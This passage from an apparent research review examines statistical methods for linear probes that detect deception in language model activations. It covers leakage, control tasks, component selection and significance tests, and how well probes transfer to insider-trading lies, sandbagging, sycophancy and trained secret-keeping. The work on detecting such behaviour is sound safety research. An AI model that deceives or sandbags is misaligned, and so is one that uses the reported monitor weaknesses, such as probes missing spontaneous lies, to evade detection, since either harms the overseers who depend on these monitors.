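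AUROC becomes unreliable when a test set has few positives. Camacho simulated ten test sets of 1,000 examples with the same classifier. The AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.86 when 30% of examples were positive and from 0.77 to 0.89 when 1% were. The wider range comes from having only ten positives, so a larger test set would fix it even if 1% were still positive. Error counts can also mislead, because with 1% positives, a detector that never raises an alarm can make fewer errors than a useful one. Camacho proposes weighting errors by their consequences. For a deception monitor, that means deciding in advance how many false alarms are as bad as one missed lie.

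### Splitting by source

Chemists often measure the same sample several times, and these replicates must all go in the same fold. Otherwise the model can predict a test sample well just because the training data contains a replicate of it. The equivalent for activations is any group of texts with a common origin, whether that is a question, a scenario, a prompt template or a sampled conversation.

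*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* reports a leak caused by exact duplicates. Short or formulaic replies had produced identical activation vectors, and ordinary cross-validation placed some of these in both the training and the test folds. The paper's control probe, which compares models fine-tuned on unrelated data, scored suspiciously close to 1. Bitwise comparison of the vectors confirmed the duplicates, and grouping each cluster of duplicates into a single fold removed the leak. The control probe still scored near 1, so the duplicates weren't the main reason for its high scores.

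The same paper checked whether its main probe, which separates models trained on correct and incorrect answers, benefited from having the same question in both training and test folds. Keeping each question in one fold lowered the AUROC by at most 0.019, and by less than 0.007 in most models, so shared questions had little effect. Rewording the questions, however, reduced the AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59. The paper concludes that the direction depends on the wording. But the original computing environment had been lost, and the models in the rewording test may have been fine-tuned with different settings from those in the main experiment, which could also explain the drop. A probe tied to exact wording should also have failed on a different set of exam questions, but it scored above 0.99 in four of the five models.

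Leakage can lower a score as well as raise it. With contrast pairs, the nearest training example to a held-out deceptive reply is usually the honest reply from the same pair, so splitting pairs between training and test data biases the probe toward the wrong label. Suppose there are 100 pairs, 100 equally noisy dimensions and no real difference between the classes, and the members of a pair share 90% of their variance. If five-fold cross-validation assigns replies to folds individually, the difference in means has an AUROC of about 0.1. Reporting the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC would turn this into a misleading 0.9. Keeping each pair in a single fold gives the correct value of 0.5.

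Templates need the same treatment as questions. Brzezinka's data also cover writers, musicians and cities. Questions about people began with the Polish for "Who is", and those about cities with "What is". Probes trained on one kind of person worked almost perfectly on the other two, but in the 7-billion-parameter model a probe trained on cities had an AUROC of only 0.64 on athletes. Brzezinka then asked about cities and writers with the same neutral opening, "What do you know about". Probes trained on writers now had an AUROC of at least 0.999 on cities in all four models, but those trained on cities still reached only about 0.82 on writers in the two largest models. The difference in templates therefore explains the failure from people to cities, but only part of the failure from cities to people. A random split within either template would have revealed neither failure.

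### Control tasks and matched controls

A permutation test checks whether a score could arise by chance, while a control task measures how much of it the probe could achieve by memorising. Braun credits control tasks to Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on random labels and called the difference between the real and the control accuracy selectivity. In their version, each word has the same random label wherever it appears, so a probe can do well on new sentences by recognising the words. For deception data, one could give each topic a random label and test the probe on new replies about the same topics. If the probe does nearly as well on these labels as on the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that the model represents deception.

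Braun's own problem is detecting whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. A probe that separates suspect questions from unseen ones might succeed just because the two sets differ as text. An obvious control is to train the same probe on simple text features, such as character sequences and word lengths, and count only the accuracy that activations add. Braun shows that this comparison is biased if the two sets of features differ in size. In simulations with 96-dimensional activations and no real contamination, the results were:

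| Features in the control | Control accuracy | False positives (nominal rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.61 | 53% |
| 1,200 | 0.57 | 99% |

The larger control carried just as strong a signal, but the probe found it less accurately among the extra dimensions, which made the activations look better by comparison. Noise accumulation hurts any direction when dimensions outnumber examples, and here it weakens the control instead of the probe on the activations. Character sequences can easily number in the tens of thousands, so a control that looks thorough can be the most misleading. The control and the activations also need the same number of examples. In one of Braun's two simulators, estimating a baseline on half as many examples raised the false positive rate from 7% to 22%.

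Braun addresses this by testing how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. The control's accuracy is the same at every layer, so it cancels when layers are compared. But text differences can also be easier to read at some layers than at others. Correcting for that requires another baseline, which was noisy in real models. Allowing for this noise raised the p-value of the paper's one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

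For deception probes, a simpler option is to average the text's input embeddings, taken before the first layer. Braun includes this average among the text features. It has the same number of dimensions as the activations and contains nothing the model has computed from context. Its effective dimensionality may still differ from that of the activations, but using it avoids most of the bias.

### Independent test sets, and how activations differ from patients

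Splitting a dataset makes the test part independent only of what happens after the split. As Camacho points out, the two parts still share everything before it, including the laboratory, the instrument and the batch of samples. If a model is meant to work in any laboratory, the test samples should come from a different one. For a deception probe, the equivalent is a test set with scenarios from another author, new templates and preferably a different method of labelling. How different the test set should be depends on how the model will be used. In Camacho's example, two groups of patients from the same hospital may be enough for a model used only in that hospital. Similarly, two sets of conversations from one company's customer service assistant may be enough for a monitor used only on that assistant.

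AI researchers differ from chemists here, mostly to their advantage. Recruiting 500 new patients can take years, so chemists work hard to get a reliable estimate from 60. Recording activations for 500 new texts takes minutes. Researchers who can write new scenarios should therefore use nested cross-validation during development and judge the final direction on fresh data. They can also replace a test set they have looked at too often, and they can change one thing at a time, as Brzezinka did by rewording the questions about cities, whereas a chemist can't remeasure a patient with a different age or diet.

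However, extra text is easy to collect only when it is of the same kind. Suppose someone samples 20 replies to each of 50 scenarios, and half of the variance in the probe's scores comes from the scenario. The average score from these 1,000 replies is then only as precise as one from 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 95 independent replies. Grading spontaneous lies can also be expensive, and the deception that safety researchers most want to detect may be too rare to collect many examples. For that kind of data, safety researchers are nearly as short of examples as chemists are.

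## How many components to keep, and which ones

Anyone who fits PLS or PCA has to decide how many components to keep. Nested cross-validation can score the whole procedure fairly, including that decision, but the meaning of the chosen number depends on the selection rule. Some rules estimate how many components predict new labels best, others how many do better than chance, and others how many are needed to describe the activations. These numbers can differ several-fold on the same data, and none of them is the number of dimensions a model uses for a concept.

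### Rules based on variance and held-out error

The usual rule for PCA keeps the first k components that together explain a chosen share of the variance, such as 95%. The rule doesn't use labels, so k measures how many directions the activations vary along. A dataset with more varied topics will need more components even if deception is represented the same way.

For PLS, the simplest rule is to cross-validate models with increasing numbers of components and keep the number with the lowest held-out error, as *Variable selection with genetic algorithms using repeated cross-validation of PLS regression models* (2017) describes. The error curve is often nearly flat around its minimum, so the number selected can depend on how the data are randomly split into folds. In *A new Universal Resample Stable Bootstrap-based Stopping Criterion in PLS Components Construction* (2015), Magnanensi, Bertrand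 and colleagues used 33 genetic markers to distinguish tumours of the left and right colon in 267 patients. One run of five-fold cross-validation selected five components, but the average over 100 runs was eight.

The one-standard-error rule takes the smallest number of components whose cross-validated score is within one standard error of the best. It gives up a little estimated accuracy for a simpler model, so it tends to keep too few components rather than too many.

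Chemometricians also use a version of Q² that judges each new component separately:

Q²ₕ = 1 − PRESSₕ / RSSₕ₋₁

Q²ₕ is 1 − PRESSₕ/RSSₕ₋₁, where PRESSₕ is the held-out squared error with h components and RSSₕ₋₁ is the training squared error with one component fewer. The convention is to keep component h if Q²ₕ is at least 0.0975. This means the square root of the held-out error is at least 5% below the square root of the smaller model's training error, since 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

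This rule is strict because it compares a held-out error with a training error, and for activations it can be far too strict. In the earlier example, with 4,096 independent dimensions, 100 examples per class and a real gap of 3 standard deviations, the first component passes narrowly, with a Q² of about 0.12 under five-fold cross-validation. But that component already fits about 96% of the variance of the training labels, so a second would pass only if it brought the held-out error below 4% of the label variance. With one component, the held-out error is about 88%. The rule therefore stops at one component, even if a second would improve held-out prediction.

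The Q² rule keeps too few components when the labels are noisy, even in low dimensions. Magnanensi and colleagues simulated data with three true components and found that Q² selected about the right number only when the labels contained almost no noise. On a standard teaching dataset with 33 observations and 10 variables, Q² selected one component, although a full analysis supported four.

In *Determining the Number of Components in PLS Regression on Incomplete Data*, Nengsih, Bertrand and colleagues (2018) simulated data with two, four or six true components and deleted 5–50% of the values. They found that Q² with leave-one-out cross-validation was more reliable than the information criteria AIC and BIC, which consistently selected more components than Q², sometimes three or four more.

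### What a PLS component costs

Information criteria don't hold out any data. They add a penalty for complexity to the training error, and BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, does so as follows:

BIC = RSS + log(n) · σ² · DoF

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise and DoF is the model's degrees of freedom, which is the sum over all examples of the rate at which each example's fitted value changes as its own label changes. A model that reproduces every label has n degrees of freedom, and one that always predicts the average label has one.

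Regression on k principal components has k + 1 degrees of freedom, because the labels don't affect the components. In PLS, changing a label also turns the directions themselves. Krämer and Sugiyama (2010), in *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression*, derived an unbiased estimate of the resulting cost. For a model with one component, they prove that

DoF ≥ 1 + (total variance) / (variance along the largest axis)

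as long as the largest axis holds no more than half the variance. Both variances refer to activations with every coordinate standardised. The ratio on the right is the stable rank, which is also 1 divided by the first principal component's share of the variance. It never exceeds the effective dimensionality D from the discussion of chance separation.

In the 4,096-dimensional example, the stable rank of the 200 training examples is about 134, so a single PLS component uses at least 135 of the 200 available degrees of freedom. Krämer and Sugiyama's exact formula gives about 190 for random labels, which is why one component could explain 95% of the variance in those labels. If the variance of the examples instead falls off as 1/j along the j-th axis, the stable rank is about 9 and the lower bound falls to 10.

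A small number of PLS components is poor evidence that the model is simple. On an air pollution dataset with 12 variables, Krämer and Sugiyama found that cross-validation selected fewer components for PLS than for regression on principal components, but the PLS models used more degrees of freedom and predicted about equally well. With three components, PLS used more than ten degrees of freedom. The same caution applies to Heinzerling and Inui's finding that PLS needs fewer dimensions than PCA to predict birth years and populations.

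BIC needs this corrected count of degrees of freedom. In simulations with 50 training examples and 10 to 210 predictors, models chosen by BIC with Krämer and Sugiyama's count predicted as well as those chosen by ten-fold cross-validation. When BIC counted each component as one degree of freedom, it selected too many components, and the resulting models predicted considerably worse with 90 or more predictors.

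Even with the correction, BIC was unreliable in a harder test. With 20 examples and 25 to 50 predictors, Magnanensi and colleagues found that it selected 19 components in about 6% of runs, and they advise against using it when predictors outnumber examples. This is probably because BIC also needs an estimate of σ², which is usually RSS/(n − DoF). When a model nearly reproduces its training labels, RSS and n − DoF are both close to zero, so the estimate is unstable. Cross-validation is safer for activations.

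### Components and concept dimensions

The number of components that predicts best can differ from the number of dimensions in a concept, even when that number is estimated perfectly. In the heartbeat example, there was only one signal, but PLS needed a second component to correct the first.

In *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki show that when coordinates are correlated, the number of components kept can be much larger than the dimension of the concept. They planted a single direction in 4,000 examples, so that it explained 70% of the variance in the labels, and used the one-standard-error rule to choose the number of components. The rule usually kept two components when the coordinates were independent, but five or six with real word vectors, whose coordinates are correlated. The extra components improved held-out predictions, even though the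 planted concept had only one dimension.

The number of components also can't show whether several directions contribute to a label. When Lenartowicz and Plisiecki planted three directions that all contributed to one label, PLS found a single direction close to the planted subspace, with a cosine of about 0.9 or more when the signal was strong. It recovered almost nothing of the other two dimensions. The label depends only on a weighted sum of the three directions, so separating them would take several labels, as in reduced-rank regression.

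### Testing components in order

A sequential test adds components one at a time and stops at the first that fails. Magnanensi and colleagues compute the components on all the data, then resample the examples 500 times and keep a component if its regression coefficient stays reliably above zero. In their simulations, this test was less sensitive to noise than Q² and more stable than BIC. But it resamples scores that PLS has already fitted to the labels. With thousands of dimensions, the first component would pass even if the labels were random, because its scores would explain nearly all the variance in the training labels. Their simulations had at most 50 predictors, so this problem wouldn't have been obvious.

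Lenartowicz and Plisiecki avoid it by testing each direction on examples that played no part in fitting it. Their basic test has four steps:

1. Split the examples into two random halves.
2. Fit PLS with one component on the first half, predict the labels in the second half, and record the correlation r between predicted and actual labels.
3. Transform it to z = arctanh(r), which makes its distribution closer to normal.
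4. Repeat for J random splits, usually 50, and compare the average z with its standard error.

The difficulty is in the standard error. Fifty splits of the same examples are not 50 independent experiments, and an ordinary t-test that treats them as independent found a significant result in 27–40% of datasets with random labels. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki use a correction that Nadeau and Bengio published in 2003:

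t = z̄ / (S · √(1/J + n₂/n₁))

Here z̄ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the J values of z, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the fitting and testing parts. With equal halves and 50 splits, the correction makes the standard error about seven times larger. Adding more splits barely reduces the corrected standard error, because n₂/n₁ stays at 1.

#### When the corrected test is valid

The correction assumes a fixed amount of correlation between the splits, which fails when one axis dominates the activations. PLS then returns almost the same axis on every split, though its sign can differ. The held-out correlation is positive if the axis's correlation with the labels has the same sign in both halves, and negative otherwise. All 50 splits therefore measure the same correlation, between the dominant axis and the labels, and the t statistic no longer follows the distribution the test assumes.

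Lenartowicz and Plisiecki recommend the corrected t-test only when there are at least 25 examples and the stable rank is at least 3, meaning the first principal component of the standardised data holds at most a third of the variance. They checked this rule on 25 combinations of design and sample size with no real signal, most of them simulated 5,000 times. At the 5% and 10% levels, every combination that met the rule had a false positive rate close to or below the nominal level. They chose the threshold of 3 by simulation rather than deriving it, and the test can be unreliable at the 1% level even when a dataset meets the rule.

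For datasets that fail the rule, they offer an exact permutation test. It keeps the same splits and applies each shuffle of the labels to all of them, then refits the direction in every split and recomputes the average z. If the examples are independent, the p-value is valid for any sample size and any distribution of variance. With one PLS component, the held-out scores are linear in the training labels, so the shuffled results can be computed without refitting, as with Braun's ridge shortcut. With 200 examples, 1,000 shuffles take 21 times as long as the corrected t-test at 75 dimensions, but only 2.5 times as long at 1,200. At 20,000 dimensions the two tests take about the same time, so there is little reason to use the approximate t-test for activations.

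The exact test also works for other methods. It kept the correct false positive rate at the 5% and 10% levels for a ridge probe and for supervised PCA, which selects the coordinates most correlated with the label before finding a principal component. The corrected t-test was too conservative for both, with false positive rates as low as 1% at a nominal 5%. With supervised PCA, every shuffle has to repeat the coordinate selection. When Lenartowicz and Plisiecki selected coordinates once on all the word-vector data and then ran an ordinary cross-validated permutation test, the test found a signal in at least 92% of datasets that had none.

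Both new tests usually detected weak signals more often than a permutation test based on Q². In a simulation with 40 English word vectors and a planted signal that explained 40% of the label variance, the corrected t-test detected the signal 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the Q² test. Across the simulations, the corrected t-test typically needed about a fifth fewer examples to reach the same detection rate.

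Contrast pairs violate the assumption that examples are independent, so the splits would have to keep each pair together and the shuffles would have to swap labels within pairs.

#### From one component to several

To test the second component, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki subtract what the first one explains from both the activations and the labels, then run the same test on what remains. They continue in order until a component fails. This needs no correction for multiple testing if each test is valid. The procedure can keep a useless component only if the first useless one passes its test, and with a valid test at the 5% level that happens at most 5% of the time.

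The proof of this guarantee covers only a simpler version, with one random split and all the components fitted on the first half. It assumes that activations and labels are jointly Gaussian, which yes-or-no labels can't be. A permutation version doesn't need that assumption, but it tests whether a component's scores are independent of the remaining label variation, not whether they improve the prediction. The evidence for the version with repeated splits comes from simulations. The highest rate at which the sequence continued past the planted signal was 6.8%, against a nominal 5%. That rate comes from only 400 simulated datasets, so the excess could be due to chance. The simulations also covered at most three earlier components, and in some simulations the sequence stopped too soon to test the relevant step.

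#### The word-valence case

The clearest demonstration uses 13,365 English words that people rated for valence, or pleasantness. Each word has a 300-dimensional vector from GloVe, a method that gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. Cross-validated R² was 0.601 with two PLS components, 0.619 with three and 0.625 with four. A rule that favours simple models would keep only two components, but the third and fourth were both significant under the corrected t-test (p ≈ 10⁻²⁴ and p ≈ 10⁻¹¹).

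Lenartowicz and Plisiecki ran the single-split version once, and it kept all five components they tested. Each component's held-out correlation with what the earlier components had left unexplained was, in order, 0.74, 0.34, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.06. The fifth component is almost certainly real, but it explains only about 0.3% of the remaining variance. A test on 6,683 held-out words can detect an effect this small. With 245 independent held-out examples, a correlation of 0.11 would only just reach significance and one of 0.06 would not. The number of components that pass therefore depends partly on sample size, and passing is weak evidence that a component is worth keeping in a detector.

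#### What a rotated axis inherits

Individual PLS components are often hard to interpret, so researchers may rotate them into axes that each load strongly on a few recognisable features. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki do this with varimax, a standard rotation method. Rotating within the subspace doesn't change the model's predictions, so a significant result for the whole subspace still holds. But the tests of individual components apply only to the original ones in their original order. A rotated axis mixes several components, so only the joint test covers it, and it has no separate p-value.

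In the valence data, one rotated axis contrasted words such as "industrial" and "containing" with words such as "blessings" and "compassion". Lenartowicz and Plisiecki think this axis corrects the main direction, which overrates emotional words and underrates technical ones, rather than representing a second dimension of valence. They support this with a simulation in which two planted directions affected the label. The second rotated axis tested as significant in about 91% of runs, but its average cosine with the second planted direction was never above 0.3. They used the significance test there as a diagnostic, and a significant result didn't identify a concept.

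Lenartowicz and Plisiecki planted an artificial signal in word vectors averaged from the outputs of XLM-R, a multilingual transformer. The corrected t-test detected it about as often as in GloVe vectors. This result is encouraging, but it is the closest they came to testing probes of deep-network activations, and it doesn't show how the tests behave with real concept labels and repeated scenarios.

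### Choosing components that transfer

All these rules judge components on data from the same source. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars studied which components still work when the data change. Their source data were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies in role-playing scenarios where it had an opportunity to lie. Removing ambiguous replies left 59 honest and 172 deceptive ones. They averaged the layer-15 activations over each reply, standardised them and kept the first 100 principal components.

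They then tested logistic probes on three target datasets. In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit using inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, the model has already hidden its use of inside information and has to say whether it used any. In Sandbagging, the model is told to underperform on some tasks.

A probe fitted on all 4,096 dimensions of the source data had AUROCs of 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 on the three target datasets. Probes fitted on the target data, using the same 100 source components, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 in cross-validation. The 100 components therefore contained the information needed to detect deception in all three datasets, but the source probe had learned the wrong direction within them.

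To find out whether a better choice of components would fix this, Yoo and Skapars used a greedy search. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled target examples, and stopped when no addition raised it by more than 0.001. They always fitted the probe's weights on source data. The search kept 15 components on average for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. The table gives the AUROCs for the two harder targets:

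| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Source data, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source data, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source data, components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars measured the greedy scores on target examples that the search hadn't used, so the scores aren't just a result of overfitting. But the search did use other labelled examples from the same target, which wouldn't be available for a new kind of deception. The greedy result is therefore an upper bound on what selecting components could achieve with source data alone. Anyone who had those labels could do slightly better by fitting a probe on them directly, so the greedy search isn't a practical method.

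#### Rankings that fail

Keeping the same number of highest-variance components matched the greedy search only on Insider Trading Confirm, the easiest target. Ranking components by their weight in the source probe did no better than using all the dimensions. Ten of the 15 components with the largest source weights were among the first 12 principal components, but the greedy search for Insider Trading Confirm chose none of the first 27.

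Ranking components by the weights of a probe fitted on target data also used the target labels, but it failed too. It worked well on Insider Trading Report, but on Sandbagging the resulting probe scored below chance. The final probe takes its weights from the source data, so a component that separates the target classes can still make the probe worse if its weight has the wrong sign or size.

No component appears in all three greedily chosen sets, and the two insider-trading sets have none in common, although their datasets concern the same scenario. These choices therefore don't support the idea of one general deception subspace. Part of the lack of overlap may be estimation error. With 231 source examples, the later principal components have similar variances, so a new sample would probably yield different axes. Running the same search on randomly rotated versions of the 100 components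 would show whether the principal axes matter or whether the search would work as well with any 100 axes spanning the same space.

#### Selection by a language model

Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components without target labels. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring source examples, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They told it to give low ratings to components that reflected surface cues or task-specific wording. GPT-5-mini rated no component above 6, and it gave 19 components a 6 in both runs.

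A source probe on those 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the baseline and the greedy result on Insider Trading Report, and 25% on Sandbagging. It beat probes on the top 19 components by variance and on the 81 components that the language model had not selected. The descriptions of the selected components include denying or deflecting versus giving specific details, and hedging in the style of a public relations statement.

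The language model's ratings only partly agreed with the greedy search. Five components appeared in the greedy sets of two targets, and three of them received the top rating, compared with about one expected by chance. Another received a 3 because it seemed to contrast medical leave with project updates, yet the search picked it for both Insider Trading Report and Sandbagging. Either the description missed something or the component helped by cancelling another component's error, as later PLS components do. Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on any component to test its effect on the model.

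Their results come from one model, one layer and one source dataset. They chose the layer because an earlier study had found the best transfer between datasets there, so the set-up already used some information about transfer. The baseline had the same advantage, so that doesn't explain the improvement over it.

### Significant on the source, useless on the target

A held-out test on source data can't distinguish a general sign of deception from a cue that accompanies deception only in that dataset. Yoo and Skapars didn't run significance tests, but the components their source probe weighted most heavily are the kind that would probably pass them and then fail to transfer.

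The reverse can also happen. Suppose one component tracks a cue specific to the source data and another tracks a general sign of deception. The class means differ by 2 on both components. Within each class, the two vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.32 for the cue and 2 for the general sign. On the source data, the cue alone has an AUROC of almost 1 and the general sign alone has 0.76. LDA gives the cue 40 times as much weight as the general sign.

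If a sequential test takes the cue first, the general sign has a correlation of only 0.15 with the part of the label that the cue doesn't explain. With 115 held-out examples, half of Yoo and Skapars' source data, the general sign would fail a test at the 5% significance level about half the time. Suppose the cue no longer differs between honest and deceptive replies in the target data, while everything else stays the same. The probe that uses both components drops to an AUROC of 0.54, while a probe on the general sign alone, which the test might have discarded, still has 0.76.

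With more source data, the test would keep both components, but the cue would still dominate the probe. To find out which component transfers, researchers need a second labelled dataset in which the cue is absent or reversed. Tests on source data can still rule out directions that reflect only chance, and researchers can then use the second dataset to choose among the remaining components. The final score has to come from a third dataset, because the components that suited one of Yoo and Skapars' targets mostly differed from those that suited another.

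## Whether directions carry over to new kinds of deception and harm

Since 2025, researchers have tested deception directions on many kinds of lie absent from the training data. A direction that separates honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly in one dataset often does no better than chance in another, and sometimes does much worse than chance. One main explanation is that models have no single direction for deception, so each kind of lie needs its own detector. The other is that models do have one but the training data failed to isolate it, in which case better data should find it.

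### The usual tests and the Apollo probe

Most tests use instructed lies, role-play, the insider trading and sandbagging scenarios, or sycophancy, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

Much of the later work starts from a logistic probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025. They trained it on pairs much like Zou and colleagues', in which the same true statement follows an instruction to be honest in one case and dishonest in the other. They left out each statement's last five tokens so that the remaining text could still be completed truthfully or falsely. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, this probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging, although its training data contained neither.

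Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.

The same recipe did much worse on a smaller model and a wider range of lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets on Gemma 2 9B, with 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on a dataset where the model is under pressure to contradict facts it knows. The probe also flagged harmless fiction. When the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, it answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The probe flagged that answer as deceptive, perhaps because telling the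 truth went against the instructions.

### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lie at once. It contains 72,863 honest and dishonest replies in seven datasets, all written by the four open-weight models under test. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. One of the benchmark's detectors, the Mean Probe, learns from instructed pairs like Apollo's and reads layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained the same kind of probe at layer 40, the middle of the model. The AUROCs were:

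| Dataset | The lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | A false claim about itself, to win the user over | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | A false statement about the world | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | A false account of a trade | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-pressure choice | A wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | A denial of knowing a hazardous answer | 0.12 | 0.94 |
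| Gender secret | A denial of knowing the user's gender, by a model trained to keep it secret | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Both columns use the same training data and method, but the results for insider trading and the knowledge report are almost reversed. A probe trained on instructed lies appears to work on insider trading at layer 20 but not at layer 40, so testing only one of these layers could be misleading.

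The 0.94 on the knowledge report is also weaker evidence than it looks, because checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Of the 139 lies in that dataset, 125 deny knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The layer-40 probe's AUROC fell to 0.779, while the top 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733. Random directions can do this well probably because a few axes account for most of the variance in real activations, so almost any direction picks up whatever differs along those axes, such as the topics of the questions.

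A probe that ranks replies well can also fail to detect lies at a practical threshold. At a threshold that flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, the layer-40 probe detected none of the 139 lies. The best detector overall in the benchmark was a language model that read the transcript, but it couldn't detect the false denials of knowledge because the transcript doesn't show whether the tested model had that knowledge.

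### Trained and spontaneous lies

Some failures may come from flaws in the test. Researchers often fine-tune a model to hide something and treat its denials as lies, but the model may believe the denial or repeat it by rote. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Cooney and colleagues also found mislabelled examples in the harm-pressure data.

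Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One of them reasons that the user is female and then denies knowing the user's gender. Detectors that had worked on prompted lies did badly on these models. The detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was 0.81–0.85 for prompted lies. On the trained models, an Apollo-style probe and a detector based on output probabilities scored 0.50–0.52, and a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" scored 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept only models whose beliefs were visible there.

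Spontaneous lies, which a model tells without being prompted to, are also hard to detect. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors scored 0.90–1.00 on prompted deception but only 0.53–0.72 on spontaneous deception by Llama models. At the threshold used in practice, they flagged 9% of the 8-billion-parameter model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70-billion-parameter model's. The paper attributes this partly to how subtle those lies are.

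### Different kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of transfer. It introduces datasets for five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. The first four have about 1,200 statements each, half of them false.

Two further datasets are about lying. For the sycophancy dataset, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered science questions, then answered them again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. The model counted as lying if it dropped its own answer for the user's, which happened 8.5% of the time. In the matching honest case, the user preferred the model's original answer, so the model agreed with the user in both cases.

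The expectation-inverted dataset puts true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Ying and colleagues count the true statements as the lies, because they go against what the user expects.

Before testing transfer, they compared difference in means, logistic regression and LDA, each combined with three ways of using the tokens. They scored each combination by its average AUROC when a probe trained on one kind of truth was tested on another. Logistic regression on averaged activations did best, so they used it from then on. The comparison slightly favours logistic regression, because they had already used it to choose the five candidate layers. It also covers only the basic kinds of truth, where transfer is easy, so it doesn't show which method would work best on sycophancy.

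Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for the five basic kinds also worked well on one another's data. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on the basic kinds, which is below chance partly because that dataset labels true statements as lies.

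A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best single-dataset probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. They describe a spectrum of directions, some of which work for every domain, some for several and some for only one. As further evidence, they used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time. New probes still worked perfectly on the kinds they were trained on, but now transferred to only some of the others.

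Post-training, which turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, seems to make the model represent sycophancy less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on the basic kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, a similar separation appeared only with a much heavier penalty on the probe, so this finding depends somewhat on how the probe is fitted.

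The general direction wasn't the best one for steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, Ying and colleagues shifted activations along each direction and measured the difference in log-probability between correct and wrong answers to factual questions. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average and the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which changed the odds by about 5% and 7%. The test favoured the specific directions, since most of them came from factual data. The sycophancy direction lowered the difference more than the general direction did.

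### Predicting transfer from geometry

Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe w_A from one dataset would do on another by comparing it with w_B, the probe trained on the second. They used a cosine weighted by the covariance Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Across pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine does worse because it counts all 8,192 dimensions equally, although the data have an estimated effective dimensionality below 100. Two probes can have very different weights in dimensions where the data vary little and still give nearly the same score as each other on every example.

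The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the 98% less surprising. If the target's own probe is nearly perfect and gives almost the same score to every example in a class, its scores carry the same information as the labels. The weighted cosine is then close to the correlation r between the source probe's scores and the labels. For balanced classes and Gaussian scores,

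AUROC = Φ(√2 · r / √(1 − r²))

which is 0.67 at r = 0.3, 0.79 at r = 0.5 and 0.97 at r = 0.8, very nearly a straight line. So the weighted cosine mostly measures transfer in another way, and it can't forecast performance on a new kind of lie because computing w_B takes labelled examples of that lie. Al Zami and colleagues found a weaker relationship when they compared directions built from different families of role-play questions, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41 for the ordinary cosine.

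The result still gives reason to treat a low ordinary cosine similarity between two probes as poor evidence that a model represents two kinds of lie separately.

### Matching the probe to the lie

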